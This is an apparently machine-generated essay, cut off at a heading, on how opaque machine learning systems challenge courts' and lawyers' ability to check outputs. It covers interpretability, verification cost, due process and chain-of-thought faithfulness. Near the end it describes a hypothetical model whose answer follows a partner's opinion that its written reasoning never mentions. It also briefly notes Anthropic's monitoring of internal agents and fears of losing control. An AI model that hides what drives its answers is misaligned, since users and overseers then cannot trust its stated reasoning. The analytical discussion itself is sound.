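# Opacity of future machine learning systems and the ability of courts and lawyers to check their outputs

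## How opacity arises and what lawyers and judges have to check

A machine learning system is software that gets its behavior from training on data. Programmers write the training procedure, but not the rules by which the finished system turns an input into an output. Such a system is opaque to anyone who cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can understand and test. Opacity therefore depends on the person, and a credit score that baffles the applicant may be clear to the statistician who built it. The largest systems are often as opaque to their builders as a credit score is to the applicant. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a research series from the company behind the Claude language models, opens with the admission that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

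Lawyers, judges and juries still have to decide whether to rely on what these systems produce. Lawyers use AI tools for legal research, drafting and sorting documents before trial. Police forces use facial recognition to look for suspects, and some American courts consult algorithmic risk scores when they decide on bail, parole or a sentence. Baker and Hobart (2025) survey these uses in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a new chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center distributes to US federal judges. They think judges can leave the coding to others but must know which questions to ask. How a system came to behave as it does determines which of those questions can be answered.

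### From a formula to a network

Some models are small enough to work by hand. Suppose that a county court uses the following score, invented here for illustration, to estimate the chance that the police will arrest a defendant again within two years:

score = −2 + 0.8 × prior arrests − 0.05 × (age − 18)

The numbers −2, 0.8 and 0.05 are the model's parameters. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns the score into a probability:

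probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where e is about 2.718

For a defendant aged 28 with two prior arrests, the score is −2 + 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.9, which gives a probability of about 29%. A third arrest raises the score to −0.1 and the probability to about 47.5%.

A defense lawyer can check and challenge this formula with a calculator. If the third arrest belongs to another man of the same name, she can show the judge exactly how much the mistake changed her client's score. She can divide 0.8 by 0.05, find that one arrest counts for as much as sixteen years of age, and argue that this is absurd. She can also see that the formula has no term for race or neighborhood, though she may want to argue that arrest counts partly reflect where the police patrol.

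The value 0.8 comes from training, not from anyone's choice. The builders of such a score collect the records of past defendants, including whether the police arrested them again. They start with arbitrary parameter values, compute a probability for each record, and measure how far the probabilities are from what happened. Then they adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat until the error stops shrinking. Finally, they test the result on records held back from training. Baker and Hobart warn that leakage between the two sets of records makes a model look better than it will perform on new cases.

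A neural network repeats the same kind of arithmetic as the invented risk score, on a far larger scale. Baker and Hobart illustrate a single artificial neuron with an example adapted from IBM. A surfer, Sam, multiplies water temperature, wave height, weather and recent shark sightings each by a weight, which is negative for sharks. He adds the results and goes surfing if the total passes a threshold. A network has thousands or millions of these neurons arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Engineers call this "deep learning" when there are several layers between the input and the final output.

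A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next fragment. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning. The model produces one or more answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and the training procedure shifts the parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether a calculation is right. Nobody has to show the model how to reach a good answer. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, gives an example from the board game Go. Google's program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that its programmers could not explain. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, mastered the game in three days, and beat the earlier program by 100 games to none.

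Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its first stage of training. According to the second International AI Safety Report, as excerpted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training techniques.

Anyone with all the parameters of a large network and enough computing power can recompute its outputs, but they can't repeat the defense lawyer's exercise. Her 0.8 multiplies a named input, prior arrests. In a deep network, nearly every parameter multiplies the output of another unit, and no one gave those units a meaning. Suppose one parameter is 0.3 and multiplies the output of unit 4,117 in the twentieth layer. We can't interpret the 0.3 without knowing what unit 4,117 responds to, which depends on everything in the nineteen layers before it. Its effect on the network's answer also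 depends on the layers after it. Adding one arrest to the input changes values throughout the network and may raise one defendant's risk sharply but barely move another's, so there is no single "weight of an arrest" to argue about. Size adds to the difficulty, since reading out a trillion parameters at one per second would take more than thirty thousand years.

Baker and Hobart write that when a deep learning model predicts reoffending, the judge and the lawyers might not know how much weight, if any, the model gave to race, location, past convictions or the letter "S" in the defendant's name.

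Specialists in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings in terms people can understand, disagree about how long this obstacle will last. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field misread its early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. The essay drew praise and skepticism, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text and found that they generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

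Two leading laboratories have meanwhile scaled back their goals for interpretability research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from the long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks toward research likely to help safety work within about eighteen months. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, knowing what a network's parts respond to only begins to explain why a particular defendant received a particular output, which is what a court needs to know.

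### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

Opacity often has a more ordinary cause than the network itself. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity that need different remedies: deliberate secrecy by companies or the state, a lack of technical skill in the people affected, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning algorithms.

Secrecy can make even a simple formula opaque. If a vendor had sold the county its risk score and refused to reveal the parameters, the defense lawyer would see the 47.5% figure but couldn't show how the mistaken arrest had affected it. The commercial risk score COMPAS is based partly on a similar weighted equation, and its owner treats the method as a trade secret.

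A judge can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. Those who resist such orders usually argue that the secret is valuable or that people who know the formula will game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that both arguments can mask self-serving behavior by decision-makers. The gaming argument is weak against the invented score, since a defendant cannot undo an arrest or change his age. A court can also order disclosure without making the information public. Cofone and Strandburg favor staged or partial disclosure, disclosure through an intermediary, and different disclosures to different audiences, and they find that considerably less secrecy is justifiable once a court considers these options. They would also apply a rebuttable presumption in favor of further disclosure wherever a system's results differ strongly between social groups.

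Courts have long dealt with opacity that comes from a lack of technical skill. Few jurors could say what a logistic function does, but an expert witness can explain it in ten minutes. Chesterman includes in this category sprawling systems that successive teams have added to over the years, which are hard for non-specialists to understand but which a specialist can in principle explain. A defendant who cannot afford an expert may still get no explanation of such a system.

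Neither remedy removes the opacity that comes from scale and complexity, which Chesterman calls natural opacity. An order to produce the model yields a file of billions of numbers. An expert who studies the file can testify about the network's design and, if the vendor also hands over its records, about the training data and the developers' tests. That testimony may be valuable, but the expert cannot use the file to work out why the model produced a particular output, the way the defense lawyer could with her formula. Chesterman sees a few ways forward, none of them comfortable: courts can accept new forms of explanation, accept that some machine decisions have no explanation, or keep some decisions away from machines.

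One product can combine all of these obstacles. A legal research tool built on a commercial language model may have a vendor who keeps the parameters secret, a user with no training in statistics, and a network too large to read. A party who wins a disclosure order against that vendor may have removed only the smallest obstacle. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and believe a vendor who says no one can explain its system, when the system is a short equation that the vendor refuses to show. It therefore makes sense for a judge to settle early which kind of opacity the court is facing.

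### Where legal professionals meet AI outputs

How well legal professionals can check AI outputs also depends on the setting. They encounter these outputs in their own work, as evidence at trial, and in decisions or decision aids.

When lawyers use machine learning in their own work, the output is typically a research memo, a draft brief or a selection of documents. The lawyer is responsible for it, has the training to judge it, and can usually consult the sources. Baker and Hobart note that language models have produced false information, sometimes quite persuasively, and have invented legal cases. Some federal judges have responded by ordering litigants to disclose any use of generative AI and to affirm that they have verified the results.

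Machine-generated evidence is the output of a computer system that a party offers in court to prove a fact, such as a facial recognition match that links a suspect to a crime scene. The judge decides whether to admit the output, the opposing party challenges it, and the jury weighs it, but none of them asked for it and they may never have used the system. The output also tends to concern the fact in dispute, so there may be no reference book to check it against. What an accuracy figure means depends on the form of the output. The FBI has reported that its facial recognition system was 86% accurate at finding the right person in searches that returned fifty possible matches. That figure describes the whole list and gives little information about any one face on it.

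When a judge or an official uses AI to make a decision or help with one, the output directly affects someone's liberty or money. The invented risk score is an aid of this kind, but some systems produce more than a number. Chesterman describes a 2017 trial in the Wujiang District of Suzhou, China, in which software produced proposed grounds of decision in summary criminal cases, including a sentence, at one click. Other Chinese courts were reportedly experimenting with software that warns judges when a proposed judgment departs significantly from those in similar cases. The person subject to the decision has the strongest interest in checking the output but usually has the least access to the system. Baker and Hobart therefore want to know whether a human, an algorithm or some combination made each judicial decision, and whether the court documented it well enough for review and appeal.

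### Checking the output, the process or the track record

A person who does not want to take an output on trust can verify it, examine the process that produced it, or measure how often the system has been right before.

Verification means comparing the output with sources or facts independent of the system. A lawyer who receives a memo with twelve citations looks up each case to confirm that it exists and supports the point. The great advantage of this method is that it works the same way however opaque the model is. However, a careful lawyer may use up much of the time the tool saved. Sometimes there is also no independent source or fact to compare with the output. No one can verify on the day of sentencing that a defendant has a 29% chance of another arrest, and whether he is later arrested will not settle it, because either outcome is consistent with that estimate.

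Examining the process means looking at how the output was produced. The defense lawyer did this by recalculating the risk score. With a large network, the checker has to settle for examining the training data and design, or an explanation of the output. The explanation may be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method constructs it afterwards. A counterfactual method, for instance, searches for changes to the input that would have changed the result. The explanation may also be the model's chain of thought, the text that many language models write as working before they answer.

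Any such explanation has to pass two separate tests, based on principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that Baker and Hobart summarize. The recipient must be able to understand the explanation, and it must reflect how the system actually generated the output. The first test measures legibility and the second measures faithfulness. A fluent, orderly explanation can be entirely legible but unfaithful, and a judge cannot detect this just by reading it.

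To measure the track record, a tester runs the system on many cases with known answers and counts how often it errs. For the risk score, the tester could take a thousand past defendants who each received a probability near 29% and check whether the police arrested about 290 of them again. This doesn't require understanding the model, and American courts are familiar with the approach. Shelton (2025), a retired judge, lists testing and error rates among the *Daubert* factors that federal judges use to assess scientific testimony.

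A track record has limits. The case before the court may differ from the cases in the record, and the record comes from a particular version of the system. Baker and Hobart contrast AI with DNA testing because the same AI tool may be more accurate at one time than at another. They suggest that a court ask how the tool performed at the moment in dispute as well as in its original tests. Test results can also be deliberately misleading. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote code to game regulators' emissions tests, so that its vehicles seemed to emit less than they did in normal use.

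These methods suit some settings better than others. A lawyer can verify nearly everything in her own brief, so she has little need to know how the model works. Courts and lawyers often cannot verify evidence or risk scores, so they have to rely on examining the system's process and track record. If the system is also a large neural network, examining its process may reveal little, and they have to rely mostly on its track record.

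### Why law asks for reasons

In some fields, a good track record is enough. Chesterman gives the example of medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials even if no one knows exactly how they work. This raises the question of why a court could not treat a well-tested model the same way.

Courts rely on reasons to correct their own mistakes. An appeal court examines the lower court's reasons for errors of law, or errors in applying the law to the facts. Without reasons it has little to review, so a failure to give them can itself be a ground of appeal. Precedent also depends on reasons. In common law systems, the *ratio decidendi*, the legal basis of a decision, binds lower courts, so a result without reasons, even a correct one, would give later judges nothing to follow.

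Reasons also help a court see whether a decision rests on grounds that the law forbids. If a model predicted reoffending more accurately by giving higher scores to people of one race, its track record would look excellent, and error counts alone might never reveal the problem. Chesterman argues that no one would tolerate a judge who gave one racial group longer sentences, even if statistics suggested doing so, and that no one should accept it from an AI system either. The law also requires an individual assessment of each case, which a forecast drawn from a large set of cases does not provide. The court must decide what this defendant did and deserves, and data about similar people are at most part of the evidence.

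The demand for reasons has exceptions. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, though a judge guides them and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. Many administrative bodies have no general duty to explain their decisions, but statutes often impose one, and so does the common law where a decision is judicial in character. Chesterman suggests that if an official's reliance on AI made it impossible to give the reasons the law requires, a reviewing court might find the decision irrational.

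A person affected by a decision needs to know the reasons for it in order to contest it. Our defense lawyer could challenge the 47.5% because she could connect it to an arrest that was not her client's. European law has tried to secure something similar. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, though it does not cover data processing by authorities that investigate and prosecute crimes. France went further with a 2016 law on algorithmic decisions by administrative bodies. Under a later decree, these bodies must give anyone affected who asks the algorithm's parameters and their weighting, in intelligible form. An agency could do this in three lines for the invented risk score, but if it used a large neural network, it could hand over every parameter without providing anything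 intelligible.

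## Arguments that future systems will be harder to check, and the replies

A court order to disclose parameters already achieves little when the system is a large neural network. One argument holds that future systems will soon be even harder for courts to check, because training is growing more complex, fewer people can evaluate it, and lawyers and judges are not among those people. On this view, the law will lose control over the reasoning behind the AI outputs it relies on.

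### AI systems do more of the training work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* points out that this figure describes code, not people, correcting a widely shared post which claimed that 80% of the engineers had "moved to agents". *When AI builds itself* also reported that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they work the same hours as before, each of them has about an eighth of the time to think about any given line.

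Anthropic published a broader measure in September. According to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August but ran none of it with full autonomy. On the scale used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, a model "leads" a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

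The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff and models had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how much AI had led the work. An outsider therefore has to trust an AI's rating or get access to the records.

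People see only a small part of what the agents do. About 30,000 of them were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's billion-plus decisions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Human reviewers get the 50 or so most urgent.

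Grading has changed in a similar way. When people score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, a court can read the instructions they received and hear one of them testify. If another model does the scoring, the court may still have the instructions and scores, but it would have to examine a second network to find out why an answer received a particular score.

Suppose a party claims that a legal research model tends to leave out cases that favor tenants. A few years ago, the party's lawyer could have questioned the engineer who wrote the filter for the training data. Today an engineer may answer that one AI agent wrote the filter, another tested it, and she approved it along with forty other changes that afternoon. But agents can log their instructions, drafts and test results, and a good log may be more reliable than an engineer's memory of a choice she made three years ago. A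 court can order a company to produce its logs if the company kept them.

So the evidence for the first premise is strong, at least at one leading company. Anthropic also thinks the trend could become dangerous. In its scenario of full self-improvement, models build their successors and only computing power limits the pace. Rare cases of misaligned behavior could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

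### Who can still evaluate these systems

The claim that fewer people can evaluate training rests mostly on inference, because no one has counted the people who can. One relevant trend is that models are taking over judgments that researchers used to make. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Researchers who make fewer of these choices will presumably be less able to explain them when they testify.

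Courts may lose testimony about design, data and tests, but this loss is easy to exaggerate, because developers could never explain a large network's reasons for its outputs. Rane (2025), in the paper *Position: AI's growing due process problem* for the machine learning conference ICML, makes the same point about today's largest models.

Rane says that if only people with years of computer science training can use the available methods, lawyers are "woefully unprepared" to challenge an AI system in court. Court proceedings often do not even mention what kind of system is at issue. Machine learning researchers would ask this first, because the possible remedies depend on whether the system is a logistic regression like the invented risk score, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined by vote) or a language model with 100 billion parameters.

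Rane's main case study gives some reason for optimism, however. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts that Idaho had made to their state aid using a statistical tool. The state called the tool a trade secret, but the court rejected that argument. It came out that the builders had used only 733 data points and thrown away more than half of their records, and that by the state's own estimate 15% of people would get an inadequate budget. The lawyers won without degrees in machine learning, but the tool was a small statistical model that ran at least partly in a spreadsheet. Faults in a large network would have been harder to find.

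The terms "specification" and "assurance", from AI safety research, help to show which part of the work lawyers can do. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, uses "advanced artificial judicial intelligence" for a system that could replace the vast majority of human judicial decision-making. Such a system would have to surpass people only at a judge's work. In *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023) ask how anyone could get such a system to follow a given set of values reliably, setting aside the familiar debate about which values it should have. They divide the problem into specification and assurance.

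Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind use three categories in a scheme that *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* announced in 2018. Specification means stating what the system should do. Robustness concerns whether it keeps working in unusual or hostile conditions. Assurance means being able to tell whether a running system does what it should, and to step in if it doesn't. DeepMind's researchers also distinguish three specifications that can differ from one another, which MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* calls the wish, the design and the behavior.

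A state might want a model to decide small disputes between landlords and tenants correctly under its law, but training might actually reward agreement with past judgments. The model might then learn a habit nobody asked for, such as favoring whoever files the longer statement, because in those past cases longer statements usually came from parties with lawyers, and those parties usually won.

A housing lawyer needs no engineering knowledge to spot a gap between what people want from a system and what it was designed to do. She knows that many past tenants lost only because they failed to appear, so past judgments are a poor guide to who was right. She can also suggest testing whether the system favors longer statements by submitting the same dispute twice, with one side's statement padded the second time. An engineer has to run the test and repair the model, but only someone who knows the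 law can say what the correct decision would have been. The premise that lawyers and judges cannot evaluate these systems is therefore wrong about much of specification, though it is closer to the truth about assurance.

### What the law would lose

Chesterman links opacity to three kinds of bad decision. Inferior decisions go uncorrected because nobody can scrutinize them. Impermissible decisions rest on forbidden grounds such as race or gender. Illegitimate decisions lack a process that matters as much as the answer, and the clearest example is a judgment without reasons.

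Detecting some of these harms does not require understanding the model. Counting errors on past cases can expose inferior decisions. Comparing results across groups, or changing one detail and running the case again, can expose many impermissible decisions. However, greater accuracy does not make an illegitimate decision legitimate.

Rane bases a constitutional argument on this last kind of harm. Under the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, American governments may not take a person's life, liberty or property without due process, which generally includes notice of the reasons, a chance to contest them and a neutral decision-maker. Even full disclosure of a modern AI system would not tell the person the reasons for a decision, so Rane concludes that such systems are incompatible with due process and should not make decisions that require it. Rane is more lenient toward simple models such as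 logistic regression, which an agency might use if it ranked the inputs by importance and explained them in plain English.

It does not follow from nobody being able to explain the network that nobody can give the notice due process requires. Due process requires reasons that a person can contest, and a language model can write those. It has never required proof that an official's stated reasons were the true cause of the decision. It is harder to tell whether the model's written reasons have anything to do with the decision, and researchers have begun to test this by examining chains of thought.

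Discrimination and secrecy seem solvable to Winter, who worries most that handing judgment over to advanced AI could threaten judicial independence and the separation of powers, and could contribute to digital authoritarianism. A government that wants to influence a thousand judges has to pressure each of them, and many will object, but if every court used the same model, one quiet change to it might be enough.

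### The cost of verification

A lawyer who can't evaluate a model can still verify its output, if she has the time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that she often won't gain much by it. Any increase in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. In terms of hours:

net value = time saved by the tool − time spent verifying its output

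Suppose a model drafts a brief containing 200 propositions, each with a source. The lawyer needs six minutes per proposition to open the source, find the passage and decide whether it supports the point, so checking them all takes 20 hours. The model saves her 10 hours if writing the brief herself would have taken 30, but no time if it would have taken 20.

She might be tempted to check a random 10% instead, which takes only two hours. If two of the 200 propositions are false, the chance that her sample of 20 misses both is

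(180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 0.81

or 81%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, she would have to check 155 propositions, which takes fifteen and a half hours. For a 95% chance of catching both, she would have to check 195. Sampling does much better on a sloppy draft. If 20 propositions were false, the same two-hour sample would miss them all only about 11% of the time. Spot checks are thus good at exposing a bad tool and poor at finding the rare mistakes of a good one.

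Yuvaraj traces the problem to two flaws: AI models cannot determine whether facts are accurate, and they don't show how they reached an answer, which a reader needs to see because of the first flaw. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, adds that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients and the more important it becomes to verify its output. According to the summary in LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, using another program to check the output would not help, since that program may have the same flaws.

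The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the need for verification grows correspondingly with the time a tool saves. If a tool's error rate falls by a factor of ten, so does the expected number of false statements in a brief, and in most trades people would check less. Lawyers can't do that, because their duty not to mislead the court has no exemption for rare mistakes. But courts and regulators can revise that duty, so it doesn't follow that verification must always take up all the time the tool saves.

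A practitioner's rebuttal, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), argues that lawyers have always had to verify everything, including memos by junior colleagues. It objects that Yuvaraj offers no data on whether checking AI research takes longer than checking any other research, and that plenty of litigators never read the cases they cite. A reader replied in the comments that proving that an invented case does not exist can take a long time, a problem that textbooks and citators do not cause. The reader added that verification must also cover what the model left out. This matters for the worked example, because a lawyer could spend all 20 hours confirming 200 true propositions and never learn of the one decision that defeats her argument.

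Neither side has timed lawyers at work, so neither knows whether the net value is positive. It probably varies a lot by task. For example, a lawyer who asks for ten possible seminar titles can check them at a glance.

Checking also takes up more than one person's time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that the author of a scientific paper structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it. In litigation, those readers include opposing counsel and the judge's clerk. If both check the 200 propositions as carefully as the first lawyer should have, the total comes to 60 hours.

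When verification is expensive, people may skip it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this as a growing gap between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while slow feedback and scarce experts raise the cost of verifying the result. In this model, organizations under pressure to automate deploy work that no one has verified. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) treats law as a partial exception, because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to reputation make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. The paper seems right about the incentive, but its conclusion that attorneys now check AI-written briefs before filing seems too optimistic, since courts keep catching lawyers who did not. Experiments on overreliance suggest that some people also accept wrong outputs even when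 they have the opportunity to check them.

### Why law has no equivalent of Lean

In mathematics, a machine can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a proof so explicitly that a small, fixed program can test every step against the rules of logic. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Mathematicians can therefore accept a ten-thousand-line proof from a neural network even if nobody understands how the network found it.

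The proof assistant Lean can check a proof with little human effort, but people still have to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. The statement may take up only half a page even when the proof fills a book.

Some researchers hope to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can audit. A court would have trouble supplying the first two. No formula determines when a landlord's delay in fixing the heating becomes unreasonable. Lawyers settle such questions by arguing from earlier cases, and two competent judges may disagree without either breaking a rule.

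*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how organizations use AI agents, argues that better tools should make verification easier where it is hard only because nobody has invested in them, but that the difficulty should persist where it comes from the nature of the judgment, as in legal, clinical or audit work. Checking a legal citation involves both kinds of difficulty. Software can confirm that a case exists and that a quotation matches the original. If that saved two of the six minutes a lawyer spends on each citation, her 20 hours of checking would fall to a little over 13. She would spend most of the remaining time deciding whether each case supports her argument.

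### Human judges and experts are opaque too

Winter argues that human decision-making is also a black box, and doubts the contrast drawn so far between AI and a judge who explains her decisions. People can read a court's reasons, but these don't necessarily reveal the mental process behind the decision, and they may be rationalizations of motives the judge would rather not admit or doesn't know about. Training protects against bias less than one might hope, since studies of professionals, including doctors and judges, find biases similar to everyone else's. Many laypeople also can't follow a judgment.

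This reply is strong against anyone who demands that AI reveal its true inner reasons, because human judges have never met that standard. One could extend Winter's argument by adding that a tester can have a model decide the same case a thousand times in a morning, with no memory of earlier runs and a different name for the defendant, which is impossible with a judge.

A judge's written reasons make appeal and precedent possible, even when they aren't the whole truth. People also know roughly how human judges go wrong, so a court can watch for faults such as impatience and prejudice. Rane argues that AI models behave unpredictably in ways far outside what anyone expects of a human decision-maker. A court may therefore not know what faults to watch for in a network.

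Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares opaque systems to human experts. Most people can't follow the reasoning of a structural engineer or an epidemiologist, yet they can reasonably rely on it, even with their lives at stake. A patient would need something close to a doctor's training to follow the doctor's reasoning fully. Ross argues that people mainly want transparency as a sign that a process deserves trust. If they can establish trustworthiness another way, using an opaque system may be ethical.

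Courts already rely on expert witnesses whose reasoning judges and jurors may not understand, but the opposing party can hire a second expert who does understand it and can tell the jury what is wrong with it. No one can do this for a large network. The comparison with experts therefore holds only if there is another way to check the network, most plausibly a measured record of how often it is right.

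### Judging the opinion instead of the process

In *Chief Justice Robots*, written in 2019 when no program could draft a decent brief, the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed that courts should evaluate an AI system's results and not its process. If a system reliably writes opinions that lawyers consider sound, he argued, courts should accept it, however it works internally. Volokh would require written opinions because he thinks bare rulings from a machine would not be credible, and he concedes that AI judges would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions.

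In Volokh's "Modified John Henry Test", a program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts grades the work without knowing which of it came from the machine. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer, since that is who it would replace. A program meant to replace a trial judge has to match an ordinary trial judge, and one meant for the Supreme Court has to match the experienced appellate judges who are the usual candidates.

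Volokh would have an expert panel judge a program's answers to questions of law by whether its arguments persuade them, and would test its fact-finding by a different standard. He imagines a program that writes the best argument for each possible outcome and then picks the most persuasive one. If the panel is persuaded, it has by definition concluded that the result is correct. Courts would introduce such programs gradually, first as interpreters and brief-writers, then as staff attorneys whose drafts a judge reviews, and later as judges.

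The proposal is no longer purely hypothetical. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, reports that numerous courts around the world have used automated adjudicators for the first time. The proposal also has an advantage for anyone worried about opacity, because it lets judges and lawyers do the checking, and they are well qualified to say whether an opinion is sound.

A panel can grade only what is on the page. It can't see facts the program ignored unless someone gives it the whole record and enough time to read it, which brings back the work of verification. If a program can write a persuasive opinion for either side, the choice between them also becomes crucial, and another network would presumably make that choice. If that network were slightly biased toward arguments for landlords, each opinion could look excellent on its own, and the pattern would appear only across hundreds of cases.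 Paar (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Justice Not Found*, that AI can sound like a judge, summarize evidence and state the law like one, but the essence of judging goes beyond these things. The weight of this objection depends on whether one thinks a judgment is a text or an act for which somebody is accountable.

### Trade-offs that algorithms expose

Winter also argues that algorithms can make the justice system more transparent in one respect. To evaluate their courts, citizens need to know how a decision was made and what the alternatives were. Winter calls openness about the alternatives "transparency of options", and illustrates it with a 2018 bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

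Kleinberg's team used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again after release. The algorithm used the current charge, the defendant's prior record and other factors available to judges. They then tried it on more than 100,000 other cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions.

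| Rule given to the algorithm | Simulated result compared with the judges' decisions |
|---|---|
| Jail the same share of defendants | 14.4% to 24.7% fewer missed court dates and new arrests |
| Allow no increase in missed dates and new arrests | 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people in jail |
| Keep the jailing rate and release all racial groups at the same rate | 23% fewer missed dates and new arrests |
| Match the judges' rate of missed dates and new arrests | 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics in jail |

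Before this study, a politician could say that releasing more defendants would endanger the public, and nobody could estimate the danger. After it, voters could compare several options and argue about which they preferred. The law professor Cass Sunstein found in the same data that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They treated high-risk people as safe when the charge was minor, and low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious.

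These were simulations, and the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, because the records only show what released defendants did. Judges may also have been pursuing goals that were not built into the algorithm. Still, this is good evidence that people can learn a great deal about policy from a system even when it is hard to follow case by case.

A table of trade-offs mainly benefits voters and lawmakers. A jailed defendant can't use it to learn why he is being held or to show that an arrest on his record belongs to someone else. Winter acknowledges the value of individual explanations but suspects that clear trade-offs may matter more. Defense lawyers would probably disagree. The approach also requires an outcome that someone can count, such as missed court dates, and there is no similar count of correctly interpreted contracts.

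### Whether simple models would do

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly instead of opaque ones, and that such models often suffice. Using them would avoid much of the problem. When the inputs are a few meaningful facts, such as age and prior arrests, a complicated model may find little that a short formula would miss. Rane reports that developers have not followed Rudin's advice, because deep learning performed so much better. That is a good reason to use deep learning where it does perform better, but it doesn't show that deep learning is better at predicting arrests from a short list of facts.

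Rane warns that even a simple model, such as a regression, is easy to misread, because an input that looks harmless can be a proxy for race or poverty. Experts who have the inputs and their weights can look for such proxies and adjust the model.

Rudin's position works best for scores that affect someone's liberty or benefits. A court choosing between a short formula and a large network could ask the vendor to prove on past cases that the network is more accurate, and by how much. If the difference is small, the defendant's ability to check the arithmetic probably matters more. A lawyer who wants help with a brief doesn't have this choice, because no short formula can read a thousand cases and write an argument.

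## Tests of whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Like a judge's written reasons, a language model's chain of thought identifies the issue, weighs considerations on both sides and reaches a conclusion. If it also showed what produced the answer, it could serve some of the purposes that reasons serve in law, even though nobody can read the network that wrote it. A chain of thought can hide the real reasons for an answer, as a judge's written reasons can, but a model is much easier to test than a judge.

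Suppose a bakery orders an oven under a contract that lets it cancel if delivery is "materially late", and the oven arrives twelve days late. An associate at the bakery's law firm asks a model whether the bakery can cancel, and mentions that the partner in charge thinks it can. In its chain of thought, the model discusses the clause, notes that the bakery missed its busiest week of the year, and concludes that the delay was material, so it answers yes.

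The associate then deletes the remark about the partner and asks again. This time the model reasons in its chain of thought that twelve days is not material because the contract allowed six months for delivery, and it answers no. Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so she runs each version twenty times. The answer is yes eighteen times with the remark and four times without it. The model gave the missed week as its reason for the first answer, but the bakery had missed that week in both versions. The partner's opinion changed the answer, though it never appeared in the chain of thought.

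### Planting a hint in the question

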